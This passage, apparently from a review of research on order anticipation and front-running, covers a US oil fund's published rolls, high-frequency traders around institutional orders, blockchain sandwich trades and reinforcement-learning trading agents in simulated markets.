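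Under Bessembinder and colleagues' equations, an anticipator that maximised its profit would sell about 67,000 shares before the fund sold if the impact lasted, and about 24,000 if it faded. In both cases it would buy about 33,000 while the fund was selling. The table gives the price the fund receives.

| | Temporary impact lasts | Temporary impact fades |
|---|---|---|
| No anticipator | $19.80 | $19.80 |
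| Anticipator making the fixed trades above | $19.76 | $19.82 |
| One anticipator maximising its profit | $19.73 | $19.85 |
| Many competing anticipators | $19.80 | $19.91 |

Bessembinder and colleagues found that when an order has no permanent impact, a single anticipator helps the seller as long as less than about 76% of the temporary impact carries over from one period to the next. As permanent impact grows, temporary impact must fade faster for the seller to gain. Once permanent impact is more than 2.7 times temporary impact, a single anticipator harms the seller however fast the temporary impact fades. Competing anticipators always help the seller, except when none of the impact fades, in which case they make no difference.

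Whether a market is resilient also depends on the length of a period. A market that loses 2% of its remaining temporary impact each second is not resilient from one second to the next, but only 30% of the impact is left after a minute. An anticipator that sells a second before the fund may therefore do harm in a market where selling a minute before would help.

### An oil fund that published its trading dates

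Bessembinder and colleagues tested these ideas on the United States Oil Fund, an exchange-traded fund that follows the price of crude oil. The fund holds futures, which are contracts for delivery on a later date, so every month it has to "roll" them by selling the contracts about to expire and buying the next ones. It published its roll dates and the size of its assets, so anyone could work out roughly what it would trade and when.

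Between March 2008 and February 2009, the fund's assets grew from $0.47 billion to $3.92 billion. The number of expiring contracts it sold on a roll day rose from 4,445, or 1% of that day's volume, to 85,055, or 16%. The fund wanted the official settlement price, which depends on trading in a two-minute window, and its rolls were on average larger than the whole market's volume in that window. The Wall Street Journal quoted a trader who said it was very easy to profit from this.

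The researchers obtained order-book data from the exchange, and records from the US futures regulator that identified the account behind every trade. They compared the twelve roll days with days shortly before them.

They first measured resilience in ten-second steps. On roll days, 49% of temporary impact in the expiring contract remained after each step, compared with 66% on other days. Hardly any was left after a minute. The next contract, which the fund was buying, recovered much more slowly, with 94% of temporary impact remaining after ten seconds, 69% after a minute and 33% after three minutes. If the rolls had no permanent impact, an anticipator could have harmed the fund only by trading within about 45 seconds of it in the next contract, or within a few seconds in the expiring one.

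That conclusion depends on the market treating the rolls as uninformed. Across all trades in the expiring contract, permanent impact was more than twice temporary impact. Bessembinder and colleagues calculate that if the rolls had moved prices like the average trade, the break-even carry-over would be 20% or less, instead of 76%. But the gap between the two contracts' prices widened by 44 basis points from twenty to five days before expiry, then closed completely in the last five days. This suggests that the rolls' impact was temporary, as it should be if they carried no information.

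Trading conditions were slightly better on roll days, despite the extra demand:

| | Other days | Roll days |
|---|---|---|
| Bid-ask spread, expiring contract | 1.17 basis points | 1.13 basis points |
| Bid-ask spread, next contract | 1.51 basis points | 1.40 basis points |
| Buy orders waiting near the best price, expiring contract | 48 contracts | 53 contracts |
| Sell orders waiting near the best price, next contract | 19 contracts | 21 contracts |
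| Accounts supplying liquidity, expiring contract | 9,698 | 10,470 |
| Accounts supplying liquidity, next contract | 860 | 1,416 |

The theory of sunshine trading predicts this effect, but the fund may not have caused all of it. Funds that track a Goldman Sachs commodity index also roll on a published schedule, and in five of the twelve months they started on the same day as the fund.

From the account records, Bessembinder and colleagues picked out accounts that ended each seven-day window around a roll with roughly the position they started with, and sorted them by the direction of their trades before, during and after the roll day. The only pattern that became significantly more common around rolls was trading in the same direction as the fund beforehand, then taking the other side on the roll day and afterwards. In the expiring contract, these accounts sold first and bought back later,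 like the anticipator in the two-period example. They found no sign of more accounts trading in the fund's direction on the roll day itself, as predators would.

So traders did front-run the fund, in the broad sense, but probably harmed it little because they started long before it traded. However, the researchers counted the whole roll day as one period. An account that sold a minute before the settlement window and bought back inside it would show no change in position that day, even though front-running that close to the window could do the most damage.

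The fund made such close timing difficult. It reportedly used contracts that guaranteed it the settlement price, so its counterparties could make the offsetting trades whenever they chose. Other traders knew the date of the roll and its approximate size, but not the exact minute of the trades.

Rolling was still expensive. From 2006 to 2013, prices moved against the fund by about 25 basis points before and during each roll, or about 3% a year. Bessembinder and colleagues call this moderate for such large trades, and compare it with the 9 to 18 basis points by which US Treasury prices fall before auctions. Part of the cost arose more than ten days before expiry, when the fund had usually not yet begun to trade. The gap between the contracts had already widened by 18 basis points by then, which fits front-running. Nobody can observe what the fund would have paid without anticipators, so we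 can't tell from these figures whether it gained from them overall. The fund seems to have thought one day was too short. In February 2009 it began spreading its rolls over four days, according to *20 Years Later*, a history of the fund on etf.com.

### When anticipation harms an uninformed trader

An anticipator is most likely to harm an uninformed trader if it has few competitors, trades just before or alongside the order, and waits until the order is finished before reversing its trades. The harm is greater if the price recovers slowly or few traders have room to take the other side. An uninformed trader is likely to gain if many anticipators compete, trade early enough for their impact to fade, and take the other side while the order is executing.

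With informed orders, much depends on whether the anticipator unwinds at all. An uninformed order gives the anticipator no reason to keep its position, so it will normally unwind eventually, and the main question is whether it does so during the order or after it.

In these models, more competition among anticipators helps an uninformed trader but can hurt an informed one, because early trading by many anticipators reveals the informed trader's private information.

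Informed and uninformed large traders both benefit from a longer gap between the anticipator's trade and their own order. The uninformed trader benefits because the price has time to recover, not because more noise orders arrive.

Hirschey points out in *Do high frequency traders anticipate buying and selling pressure* that trading ahead of an informed order pushes the price towards the asset's true value, while trading ahead of an uninformed one pushes it away. An investor who trades with neither party may therefore get a fairer price when the order is informed and a worse one when it is not.

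Only an uninformed trader can gain by announcing its order truthfully, since an informed trader would reveal what it knew. But an informed trader would like to be mistaken for an uninformed one, so the uninformed trader has to make its announcement credible. A fund that trades on a published calendar can do this easily. A hedge fund facing a margin call could show its lender's demand to prove that it has no choice, but predators would then also learn how much it has to sell and by when.

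## What records of real markets show

In theory, an anticipator can help or harm a large trader, and researchers have found signs of both in trading records. Most of the evidence concerns high-frequency traders, or fast traders, whose programs send and cancel orders faster than a person can react.

### How well fast traders foresee orders

Hirschey, in *Do high frequency traders anticipate buying and selling pressure*, found that when fast traders on the NASDAQ stock market buy aggressively, other investors tend to buy soon afterwards, and likewise for selling. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, report that in an early draft of the study, fast traders' aggressive trades in one second predicted those of other investors over the next 30 seconds.

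The pattern Hirschey found was stronger when other investors had more trouble disguising their orders, and some fast traders were consistently better at prediction than the rest. Both findings suggest deliberate forecasting. Hirschey also tested whether fast traders were simply reacting sooner to the same news, and this did not explain the results.

The information needed to detect a large order is largely public. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, found that recent returns and imbalances between buying and selling help predict when a large institutional trade is under way in Canadian stocks. The more strongly these signals pointed to a large purchase, the more fast traders bought on net.

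Traders can front-run a large order more easily when it is executed on a regular schedule. On 19 July 2012, the share prices of Coca-Cola, IBM, McDonald's and Apple all followed the same saw-tooth pattern. Coca-Cola's price peaked around each half-hour mark and was lowest around the start of each hour. Sağlam (2020), in *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, thinks a schedule-based algorithm may have been responsible. One of the lows came a few minutes early, which is consistent with other traders spotting the pattern and buying before the hour.

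### Whether they trade before the order

A trader can foresee an order without trading ahead of it, and Van Kervel and Menkveld had unusually good data for distinguishing the two. Two mutual funds, a pension fund and a sovereign wealth fund gave them records of 801,341 child trades in the 30 stocks of a Swedish index, from January 2011 to March 2013. These trades made up 5,136 orders. The average order was worth $2.2 million and lasted a little over four hours. At the end of each day, the exchange published the names of the member firms behind every trade, so the researchers could follow ten large fast-trading firms.

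In the hour before an institution's first trade, these firms showed no significant tendency to trade in its direction. Once a purchase had begun, they first sold to the institution and were about $20,000 short on average. They changed direction only if the purchase lasted more than about seven hours, which roughly one in six did. After 20 hours of trading, they had bought about $300,000 more than they had sold. They responded similarly to institutional sales, but took the other side less at the start.

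To check whether the fast traders were only responding to market conditions, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order with a period when the same stock had similar returns, volume and volatility but none of the four institutions was trading. In the periods matched to purchases, fast traders also sold as the price rose, but they did not later switch to buying.

This looks like back-running. Fast traders built up significant positions only alongside the third of orders with the largest lasting effect on the price, measured 24 hours after the last trade. Those orders are the most likely to have carried information.

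The data do not rule out front-running within an order, because the study measured fast traders' positions only every half hour. Measured that way, buying a second before each slice of the order looks the same as buying at the same time.

Korajczyk and Murphy found a second reason for fast traders to buy while an institution is buying. They studied about 1.2 million large trades made between January 2012 and June 2013, each worth at least 100,000 Canadian dollars. The fast traders were 68 accounts that usually cancelled orders within a quarter of a second and offered to buy about as much as they offered to sell, as market makers do.

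A market maker that has sold 1,000 shares to a pension fund usually wants to buy them back. If the fund is still buying, the two compete for shares. While a large trade was under way, fast traders closed 32% of a typical position every 15 minutes, compared with 22% at other times. In an abstract on Northwestern University's website, Korajczyk and Murphy attribute two-thirds of this competition to ordinary inventory management and one-third to back-running. That split assumes that fast traders close positions faster during a large trade only because of what they infer from it.

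### What happens to the large trader's costs

Korajczyk and Murphy also came closest to measuring cause and effect. In April 2012, the Canadian regulator began charging trading firms for each message they sent to an exchange, not just for trades. Fast traders rely on sending and cancelling huge numbers of orders, and they submitted 21% fewer orders over the next three months.

The fixed part of an institution's trading cost then rose by 3 basis points, while the part that grows with the size of the trade fell by 14.5%. The two changes cancel out for a trade of about $2.1 million. By these estimates, a $500,000 trade became about 1.4 basis points more expensive and a $10 million trade about 1.5 basis points cheaper. 7% of trades were above the break-even size, but they made up about 45% of the sample's trading volume.

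Price impact fell by 28% for the institutions whose past trades had been most profitable, and much less for the others, so fast trading seems to cost informed traders the most. This doesn't prove that trading ahead caused those costs, because the fee also made it more expensive for market makers to raise their offers when they noticed heavy buying, and higher offers also hurt large buyers.

The Canadian results also bear on whether front-runners make small, uninformed orders more expensive, as in Li's model, or cheaper, as in Xu and Cheng's. Small trades in Canada became more expensive when fast traders had to cut back, which Xu and Cheng cite as support for their model. But small orders are cheaper in that model because early trading reveals information, whereas Korajczyk and Murphy suggest that fast traders in Canada widened their spreads to recover the new fee.

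In Sweden, the average institutional order had an implementation shortfall of 8.3 basis points. The shortfall was about 9 basis points higher for the third of orders where fast traders traded most strongly in the same direction, and about 4 basis points lower for the third where they mostly took the other side. After allowing for order size, volatility and other factors, van Kervel and Menkveld found that a one-standard-deviation increase in same-direction trading was associated with about $4,480 in extra cost to the institution, but only about $850 in extra gross revenue for fast traders.

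Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that the fast traders caused the extra cost. An order that moves the price a lot is easier to detect, so high costs may attract fast traders as well as result from them. The price would also tend to rise during a well-informed purchase even if nobody had noticed the purchase.

The institutions seemed to react to being followed. After fast traders switched sides, an institution's trading volume per five minutes fell by 54%. The institutions may have been trying to avoid detection, although volume might also fall when an order is nearly finished.

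Sağlam measured the cost of trading predictably, using more than 20,000 orders in large US stocks between January 2011 and March 2012. All were meant to match the volume-weighted average price, which usually means trading more when the market is busier. Sağlam rated each order's predictability by how much its slices varied in size, how much the time between them varied, and how closely its progress followed a straight line over time.

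When an order was one standard deviation more predictable than average, it cost an extra 1.6 to 1.8 basis points, against a median cost of 2.7 basis points. In Almgren and Chriss's model, trading in equal slices is the cheapest schedule on average, but the model doesn't include rival traders. These figures suggest that the savings from trading evenly can disappear when other traders are watching for the order.

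Two changes in the market support this reading. After the SEC banned "unfiltered access", which had let some traders send orders to exchanges without their brokers checking them first, traders who placed predictable orders were harmed less. They were also harmed less when noise trading increased, which fits Xu and Cheng's model.

### When everyone can see the flow coming

Other researchers have studied trades that follow from public rules. Suppose a fund with $100 million in assets promises investors twice the daily return on an index, so it holds $200 million of exposure. If the index rises by 10%, the fund's assets grow to $120 million and its exposure to $220 million. It now needs $240 million of exposure, so it has to buy another $20 million by the end of the day. Anyone who knows the fund's assets can work this out.

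Brøgger (2019), in *The Market Impact of Predictable Flows*, examined funds of this kind that track the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the US stock market. Their daily trades were expensive for investors, but Brøgger found no evidence that predatory trading was the cause. Larger and more predictable flows moved the price less per unit traded, and trading ahead of them was not profitable after costs.

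Predictable trading may attract liquidity and lower the price impact per unit, but funds can still pay a lot in total. *When Passive Funds Affect Prices* (Todorov, 2024) reports that exchange-traded funds often make up more than 40% of the market for VIX futures, compared with less than 7% of the US stock market. According to an earlier summary of the research, trading against the funds' leverage rebalancing earned a Sharpe ratio above two, meaning that the average return above that of a safe investment was more than twice its standard deviation. A diversified stock portfolio typically has a ratio below one.

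### Does inventory explain the disagreement?

Xu and Cheng suggest that these studies reached different results because the anticipators in them behaved differently. The anticipators kept their positions while the large order was executing, as small informed traders do, in the studies that found harm, but unwound them and so supplied the large trader with liquidity in the studies that found a benefit.

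The table sets this explanation against what each study observed.

| Study | What the anticipators did | Large trader's cost | Fit with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirschey | Traded ahead of other investors | Higher | Possible, if they kept their positions |
| van Kervel and Menkveld | Took the other side, then built positions alongside long orders | Higher when they traded alongside | Good for long orders |
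| Korajczyk and Murphy | Took the other side, then reversed those trades during the order | Higher for large trades | Poor |
| Sağlam | Not observed directly | Higher for predictable orders | Unknown |
| Bessembinder and colleagues | Traded ahead of the oil fund, then unwound | Probably little affected | Good |
| Brøgger | Could not profit by trading ahead | Lower per unit for predictable flows | Not a real test |

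The Swedish study best supports the view that fast traders cause harm. When long orders ended, fast traders still held shares they had bought alongside the institution, and their trading suggests that they unwound some positions over weeks rather than hours. Xu and Cheng infer that the fast traders in Hirschey's study probably acted as small informed traders, because nothing required them to keep inventories low during other investors' orders. According to Xu and Cheng, Hirschey estimated the extra price impact on other investors at 14%.

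Xu and Cheng also compare Korajczyk and Murphy's fast traders to small informed traders, because the fast traders submitted more orders in the institution's direction. But many of those orders reduced a position. For example, a fast trader that had sold 1,000 shares to a pension fund would buy them back, and do so faster than usual while the fund was still buying. Like a round-tripper, it disliked holding inventory. A round-tripper buys first and then sells to the fund, whereas this trader had sold first, so it had to compete with the fund to buy the shares back.

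This is a further problem for Xu and Cheng's proposal to limit intraday positions. A tighter limit would give a market maker that has already sold to the fund a reason to buy back sooner.

Brøgger's result does not show that round-trippers were active either. If trading ahead of the flow loses money after costs, the liquidity may come from traders who wait for the flow and then take the other side. Competition among round-trippers may have already eliminated the profit, but low profits alone are not enough to establish that.

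Even where the inventory explanation fits, the studies also differ in why the large traders traded and how predictable their trades were. The oil fund and the VIX funds traded because their rules required it, on schedules anyone could work out. The Swedish institutions kept their plans private and seem to have traded on information. Theory predicts that the funds would attract liquidity and the institutions would attract competitors, regardless of how willing anticipators are to hold inventory.

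Sağlam's study offers a little evidence on this, because it includes predictable uninformed orders that nobody had announced. Those orders did not become cheaper to execute as they became more predictable. So an uninformed order may not attract liquidity unless other traders are confident that it is uninformed.

Some traders anticipated the oil fund's trades by days, while in Hirschey's early draft the lead was up to 30 seconds. If noise orders arrive at a steady rate, a 30-second lead on an 84-minute order gives a fast-noise ratio of about 0.006, far below Xu and Cheng's threshold of 0.155. At a ratio this low, even an anticipator that unwinds completely does harm unless its forecast is very poor. Hirschey's fast traders could therefore all have unwound completely and still have raised other investors' costs.

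A better test would follow the same anticipators' accounts around both informed and uninformed orders, with similar head starts, and check who held what when each order ended. Few researchers could get such data. In March 2014 the Swedish exchange made it voluntary for firms to reveal their trades, and many fast traders stopped doing so. The Swedish, Canadian and US order records all end by June 2013, so they are also weak evidence of how today's trading programs behave.

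### Sandwich trades on public blockchains

On a blockchain such as Ethereum, an order normally waits in a public queue until someone adds it to the next block, a batch of transactions that execute one after another. Any program can read the queue, so a bot can see orders coming without having to predict them. It can also pay to have its own transactions placed immediately before and after someone else's, which people call a sandwich.

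On many blockchain exchanges, traders deal with a pool of two assets, X and Y, instead of a market maker, and a formula sets the price. In a constant-product pool, ignoring fees, each trade must leave the quantity of X multiplied by the quantity of Y unchanged.

Suppose the pool contains 100 X and 10,000 Y, so their product is 1,000,000. A trader spends 1,000 Y. The pool now has 11,000 Y and must keep 1,000,000 ÷ 11,000 = 90.91 X, so the trader receives 9.09 X. With a bot in the way, events go like this:

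| Step | X in pool | Y in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.00 | 10,000 | |
| Bot spends 500 Y | 95.24 | 10,500 | Bot receives 4.76 X |
| Victim spends 1,000 Y | 86.96 | 11,500 | Victim receives 8.28 X |
| Bot sells its 4.76 X | 91.72 | 10,903 | Bot receives 597 Y |

The bot gains about 97 Y, or 94 Y if the pool charges a 0.3% fee on each trade. The victim receives 0.81 X less than it would have without the bot. That is worth about 96 Y at the pool's final price, so nearly all of the bot's gain comes from the victim.

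Like a round-tripper, the bot buys first and sells later, but it sells only after the victim has finished buying. Xu and Cheng's round-tripper sells in the same round as the large order, which offsets some of the buying. In the pool, trades execute one at a time, so the bot's sale comes too late to improve the victim's price. If the bot sold before the victim's turn, the pool would return to its starting point, the victim would get its full 9.09 X, and the bot would gain nothing. With no other trades in between, the bot can therefore harm the victim or leave it unaffected, but cannot help it.

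The pool's pricing formula also means that the bot doesn't need other early orders to hide its trade. In Xu and Cheng's model, front-running earns nothing without them, because the market maker learns from the orders it sees. The pool applies the same formula regardless of who is trading or why. It is therefore ideal for the bot if nobody else trades between its purchase and the victim's, because another trader could bring the price back down.

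For the same reason, the bot has no incentive to stop at half the order's size, where Xu and Cheng's anticipator stops. If it spent 10,000 Y first, the victim would receive only 2.38 X for its 1,000 Y, and the bot would gain about 756 Y before fees.

The usual defense is for traders to set a minimum amount they will accept. The trade fails if the pool would pay less. If the victim sets a minimum of 9 X, about 1% less than it expects, the bot can spend no more than about 53 Y beforehand and gains only 11 Y. A higher minimum protects the victim better but makes the trade more likely to fail because of ordinary price movements.

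Sandwiches are much easier to study than front-running in stocks. The blockchain permanently records each trade and its position in the block, and anyone can use the formula to calculate what the victim would have received without the bot. That calculation isn't possible for the oil fund or the Swedish institutions. Sandwiches are harder to identify with certainty when a bot spreads its trades across several accounts or blocks.

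Traders can also avoid the public queue by sending an order through a private channel to the firms that assemble blocks. Most bots then cannot see the order until it has executed. Another solution is to collect orders into a batch and fill them all at one price, so nobody gains by being placed just before or after someone else. An anticipator that bought earlier and sold into the victim's batch would supply liquidity, as a round-tripper does.

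The operator of a private channel and the firms assembling the block can still read the order, so the trader has to trust them not to exploit it, as a pension fund has to trust its broker.

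## Trained agents that can see a large order coming

On blockchains, people write bots specifically to sandwich trades. A trained agent starts with only a reward, usually its profit, and whatever information its designers let it see. If that information reveals a rival's order, the agent might learn to trade ahead of it. It might also learn to use the information in another way, or learn nothing useful.

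In most experiments so far, the trained agent that can see a large order coming is a market maker. A market maker has fewer ways to front-run than the anticipators in Xu and Cheng's models, so the results are better evidence of how knowledge of an order changes quotes than of trading ahead.

### Whether training leads to equilibrium

Equilibrium models show when an anticipator helps or harms a large trader, but these results apply to trained agents only if training ends near the equilibrium.

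Friedrich and Teichmann trained two small neural networks alternately in Kyle's one-round market, one to set the price and one to choose the informed trader's order. The pricing network minimised the squared gap between its price and the asset's value, and the trading network maximised the trader's profit against the latest pricing rule. Even when the trader began with random orders, the networks settled on the linear pricing and trading rules of Kyle's equilibrium within eight turns. Training took a few minutes on a laptop.

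They then tried markets for which nobody had a formula. When the asset's value had a skewed distribution, both rules became lines with a different slope on each side of the average. When the informed trader had to pay a fee on each share, its best strategy was not to trade if the value was close to the public estimate. The network learned this when the fee was half a standard deviation of the value, but its behaviour did not visibly change when the fee was a quarter. Evidently, a network can fail to learn a modestly more profitable strategy even in a very simple market.

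The trader's network also trained directly on the market maker's pricing rule, so it didn't have to learn price impact by placing orders and seeing what happened.

Learning from profits alone is harder. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tested Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each possible order earns. The test used a Kyle-type market in which the market maker kept re-estimating price impact. Even without a rival, the trader's orders were too small. The shortfall was proportional to the square root of the learning rate, which sets how far each new result shifts the estimates, so cutting the rate to a quarter halves the shortfall.

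This is probably because noise trades make the profit on a large order more variable. After a few unlucky results, the agent stops placing such orders, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. When the researchers also updated its estimates for the orders it had not placed, it learned the right size. An anticipator trained in the standard way might likewise buy less ahead of an order than theory predicts, and an observer could mistake that for restraint.

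In *ABIDES-MARL*, Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) trained an informed trader at the same time as either 2 or 20 market makers in a 20-round market. They then tested whether prices moved towards the asset's value from an opening price 30% too low or too high.

With the agents restricted to straight-line rules like Kyle's, prices did move steadily towards the value. With 20 market makers, the remaining error halved every two to four rounds. Kyle's equations, with the same uncertainty and noise, imply that the first halving would take about ten rounds. The agents had learned to move the price in the right direction, but they moved it by between 2.3 and 2.9 cents per unit, while the same equations imply about 0.4 cents.

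When the agents could choose any order and any quote, the market with 20 market makers broke down. The simulation keeps prices within 50% of the asset's value, and the informed trader tended to drive the price to the bottom of that range, whether the price had opened too low or too high. With two market makers, pricing errors didn't last beyond one round, but price impact ranged from about 3 to 15 cents per unit, depending on the opening price and whether agents could see the order book.

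Cheridito and colleagues attribute the failures to flexible agents exploiting predictability and the price limits. In any experiment on front-running, an agent's profits might likewise come from a quirk of the simulation and have little to do with its rival's order.

### A market maker that knows about the order

In *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) told their agent about the large order, so it didn't have to detect it. In their simulated order book, each order makes further orders more likely for a while, as in real markets. The large order moves the price through the orders it triggers, not through a pricing formula.

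The large trader follows a TWAP schedule and trades about one unit a second, roughly 5% of everyone else's volume. It tries limit orders first. If it has fallen behind by the last quarter of a 50-second window, it switches to market orders to catch up.

The agent is a market maker. An earlier version, which had learned to trade with no large order present, had an average annualized Sharpe ratio of 129 on its own over ten test sessions. This is far higher than an investment fund's ratio because it is converted from a few minutes of trading to a full year. For example, a strategy whose average profit over 150 seconds was three-quarters of its standard deviation would score about 150. The ratios are therefore useful mainly for comparison with one another.

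Jafree and colleagues first tested the agent that wasn't told about the order against one that traded almost twice the market's normal volume. The agent's Sharpe ratio fell to −96 against a buy order and −92 against a sell order. A market maker that doesn't expect a large purchase keeps selling as the price rises, so it has good reason to want warning of one, even if it never intends to trade ahead of it.

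They then trained a version that received a signal equal to 1 when the large trader was buying, −1 when it was selling and 0 when it was absent. In the tests, the order began halfway through a 300-second session. These are the results:

| | Buy order | Sell order |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's Sharpe ratio before the order | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| Agent's Sharpe ratio during the order | 150.4 | −5.0 |
| Large trader's shortfall without the agent | 7.05 basis points | 10.36 basis points |
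| Large trader's shortfall with the agent | 0.24 basis points | 2.31 basis points |

The agent did much better while the large trader was buying and much worse while that trader was selling. In both cases, the large trader's costs were lower with the agent present. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the agent may have profited by supplying liquidity more efficiently or managing its inventory better, rather than at the large trader's expense.

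The agent's inventory suggests that the pattern in the table could arise with little skill at using the signal. Its median position was 6 units when the signal indicated a buyer, 4 units when it indicated a seller, and zero when there was no order. So the agent had learned to hold shares whenever a large order was present, almost regardless of direction. Anyone holding shares gains when a large purchase raises the price and loses when a large sale lowers it, which is enough to produce the pattern.

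The fall in the large trader's costs is also hard to interpret, because it comes from comparing a market without the agent to a market with it. The agent is an additional market maker that posts orders at the best available prices, which could make trading cheaper whether or not it receives a signal about the large order. A comparison of the same market maker with and without the signal would isolate the signal's effect. Jafree and colleagues did measure the large trader's costs against the agent without the signal, but for a different order of only 8 units spread over 320 seconds.

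The two orders in the table may not have been the same size either. With the agent present, the large trader still traded one unit a second but started halfway through the session, so it seems to have traded only about half as much as it did alone. Price impact in this simulation grows with the square root of the quantity traded, so an order half the size should have cost about 71% as much per unit, or 5.0 basis points for the purchase and 7.3 for the sale. After this adjustment, most of the reduction remains, about 5 basis points on each side. But there were only 20 test sessions per side, and even without the agent, the order's cost differed by more than 3 basis points between buying and selling.

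Front-running was barely possible in any case. The agent could only post limit orders at the best price and cancel them, so it had to wait for someone to sell to it and could not build a position quickly. It also was not given the time, which could have let it learn that the large trader's market orders came late in each 50-second window and raise its offers just before them. Jafree and colleagues propose giving the agent the time and a network with some memory, which they think would make it more likely to learn a strategy that works against the large trader.

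With more training, the agent stopped distinguishing between buyers and sellers, and after 246 sessions its median position was 2 units for both. Jafree and colleagues therefore tested the version from session 140, whose behaviour was closer to what they expected. Choosing a version this way favours finding the expected effect, and another training run might not have produced such a version.

### Market makers that learn to expect a buyer

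Cheridito and colleagues also studied an uninformed large trader, which has to buy 1,000 units over 20 rounds. Nobody tells the market makers about the order, but they meet the same kind of buyer in all 1,000 training sessions and can learn to expect it. In each round they see the total order flow before they quote. They can't buy ahead of the large trader, so their only way to exploit it is to raise their quotes.

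The buyer was also a trained agent. Its learning algorithm had reproduced the best possible schedule almost exactly when price impact was fixed, but it did much worse against market makers that were also learning. The table gives the average price the buyer paid for an asset worth $10 in a market with an informed trader. All the other agents used linear rules, everyone could see the order book, and the buyer's only objective was to minimize its costs. The price could not exceed $15.

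| Buyer's strategy | Market opens at $7 | Market opens at $13 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together with the other agents | $14.10 | $14.99 |
| Equal slices (TWAP) | $12.18 | $14.03 |
| Best schedule for a fixed path of price impact | $12.49 | $14.39 |
| Retrained after the other agents stopped learning | $12.57 | $14.44 |

The buyer trained alongside the other agents paid almost the highest price the simulation allowed. Cheridito and colleagues tested linear trading rules in twelve settings, varying the opening price, the visibility of the order book and the buyer's penalty for leaving its order unfinished. The jointly trained buyer paid more than TWAP would have in ten settings and bought nothing in the other two. They conclude that the other agents had adapted to the buyer's behaviour and exploited it.

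TWAP's success doesn't show that a predictable schedule is safe. The market makers and the informed trader had learned to trade against a different buyer and had no chance to adapt to TWAP. If they had trained against TWAP, its cost might have risen too.

Some of the jointly trained buyer's losses also seem to come from poor learning. In the last row of the table, the buyer was retrained while the other agents were no longer adapting, and it could have copied TWAP. Yet when its only objective was to minimize cost, it beat TWAP in just one of four settings.

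With flexible rules, the cost depended mainly on which price limit the market reached. In one setting where the price opened at $7, the trained buyer waited until it had fallen to the $5 floor and then bought everything. In other settings, the buyer paid close to the ceiling.

When Cheridito and colleagues removed the informed trader, the market makers rapidly raised their quotes against the buyer, whatever the opening price, and the buyer could do little about it. In Kyle's model, by contrast, a market maker that knows nobody has private information fills the order without moving the price.

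Cheridito and colleagues attribute the result to the market makers anticipating a forced purchase, but the simulation's reward rule could produce it without anticipation. A market maker's reward is the quantity it trades multiplied by the gap between its own quote and the common price at which everyone trades, and the formula doesn't include the asset's value.

Suppose traders want to buy a net 100 units, and two market makers each charge a price impact of 1 cent per unit. Both quote 100 cents above the last price, and both earn nothing. If one of them instead charges 2 cents per unit, it quotes 200 cents above the last price. Under the rules it still gets a third of the order, and the common price is 133 cents above the last one. Its reward is 33 units times the 67-cent gap between its quote and the common price, or about 2,200 cents, and the other market maker loses the same amount.

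In Kyle's market, a market maker that quoted twice as much as its competitor would get no business. Here, whenever all the market makers have the same price impact, each can gain by raising its own, no matter who is buying or whether anyone foresaw the order. The same incentive may explain why price impact was several times too high in the earlier tests. Only the price limits, or an informed trader who sells once the price is clearly too high, stop these increases.

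The rewards of all the market makers also sum to zero in every round, so as a group they gain nothing from what the buyer overpays. The experiment shows that trained market makers can make a harmless order very expensive when their rewards are wrong, but it can't show that market makers who profit from the buyer's losses would learn to exploit such an order. Rewarding each market maker for the difference between its selling price and the asset's final value, and giving the trade to the one with the lowest price, would bring the experiment much closer to Kyle's market.

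Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided artificial price formation in *JaxMARL-HFT* by replaying a year of real orders for Amazon shares. They trained a market maker alongside an agent that had to buy or sell 600 shares, and compared the market maker with a standard formula for setting quotes.

The execution agent cut its costs by up to a fifth of a tick compared with TWAP (a tick is the smallest price step, one cent for Amazon). Its costs were higher against the trained market maker than against the formula-based one. Mohl and colleagues regard this as a sign of strategic behaviour between the agents, but leave a closer study for later.

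Nobody told the market maker about the order, and it may not have been reacting to it. It had learned to trade very rarely because even its best strategy lost about 0.2 ticks on average. A market maker that seldom trades gives the execution agent fewer shares to trade against, which could raise costs even if the market maker doesn't anticipate the order. The replayed orders also don't react to the agents, so other traders never revise their prices after seeing unusual buying.

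### Agents that can buy first

A real test of front-running needs an anticipator that can send market orders. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent that could buy or sell up to 15 units in each of 21 steps and had to end with no position. It faced no rival and no large order, so it could profit only from its own effect on the price.

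The market's flaw was that a purchase ten times as large permanently raised the price by only about 26% more. The agent could therefore push the price up cheaply with many small purchases and then sell everything at the higher price. After 500 training sessions, it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold in the last step.

This was profitable when prices were moderately volatile, and the trained agent did better in those conditions than a conventional program that used the correct model of the market but had to estimate its parameters from a limited number of trades. The conventional program did better when volatility was low. When volatility was high, even the best strategy for someone who knew the parameters exactly gave no statistically reliable profit.

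An agent can therefore learn to make money by moving a price without anyone explaining price impact to it, and a round-tripper needs this skill. But the rules forced the final sale, so the agent did not learn to unwind. The reward formula also favoured buying over selling in each step, and when Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead.

The market maker in Cheridito and Weiss (2026), *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, is closer to the kind of agent that Xu and Cheng describe. It can send market orders as well as limit orders, at several prices and in varying sizes. Its reward includes a penalty for holding inventory, which makes its profits steadier but lower on average. It must sell any position above a limit at the end.

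Some of the other traders in their simulation are predictable, because they trade in the direction of recent imbalances between waiting buy and sell orders, but none has a large order to complete. Adding a TWAP buyer to this market would give a fairer test than Jafree and colleagues' experiment, since here the agent could buy first.

The large trader can learn too. The execution agent in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) learned to do more of its trading early or late, depending on how other traders reacted to the order book. So a test in which only the anticipator learns would probably overstate the harm.

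An older group of experiments used genetic programming, which keeps a population of trading rules and repeatedly replaces the least successful with variations on the best. *Can High-frequency Trading Strategies Constantly Beat the Market?* used this method to produce fast traders from millisecond data on Apple, Bank of America and two stock indexes. These traders front-ran the order flow in four artificial markets and made persistent profits. However, the researchers had cast them as "scalpers", and the more of that role they built in, the less surprising the result is.

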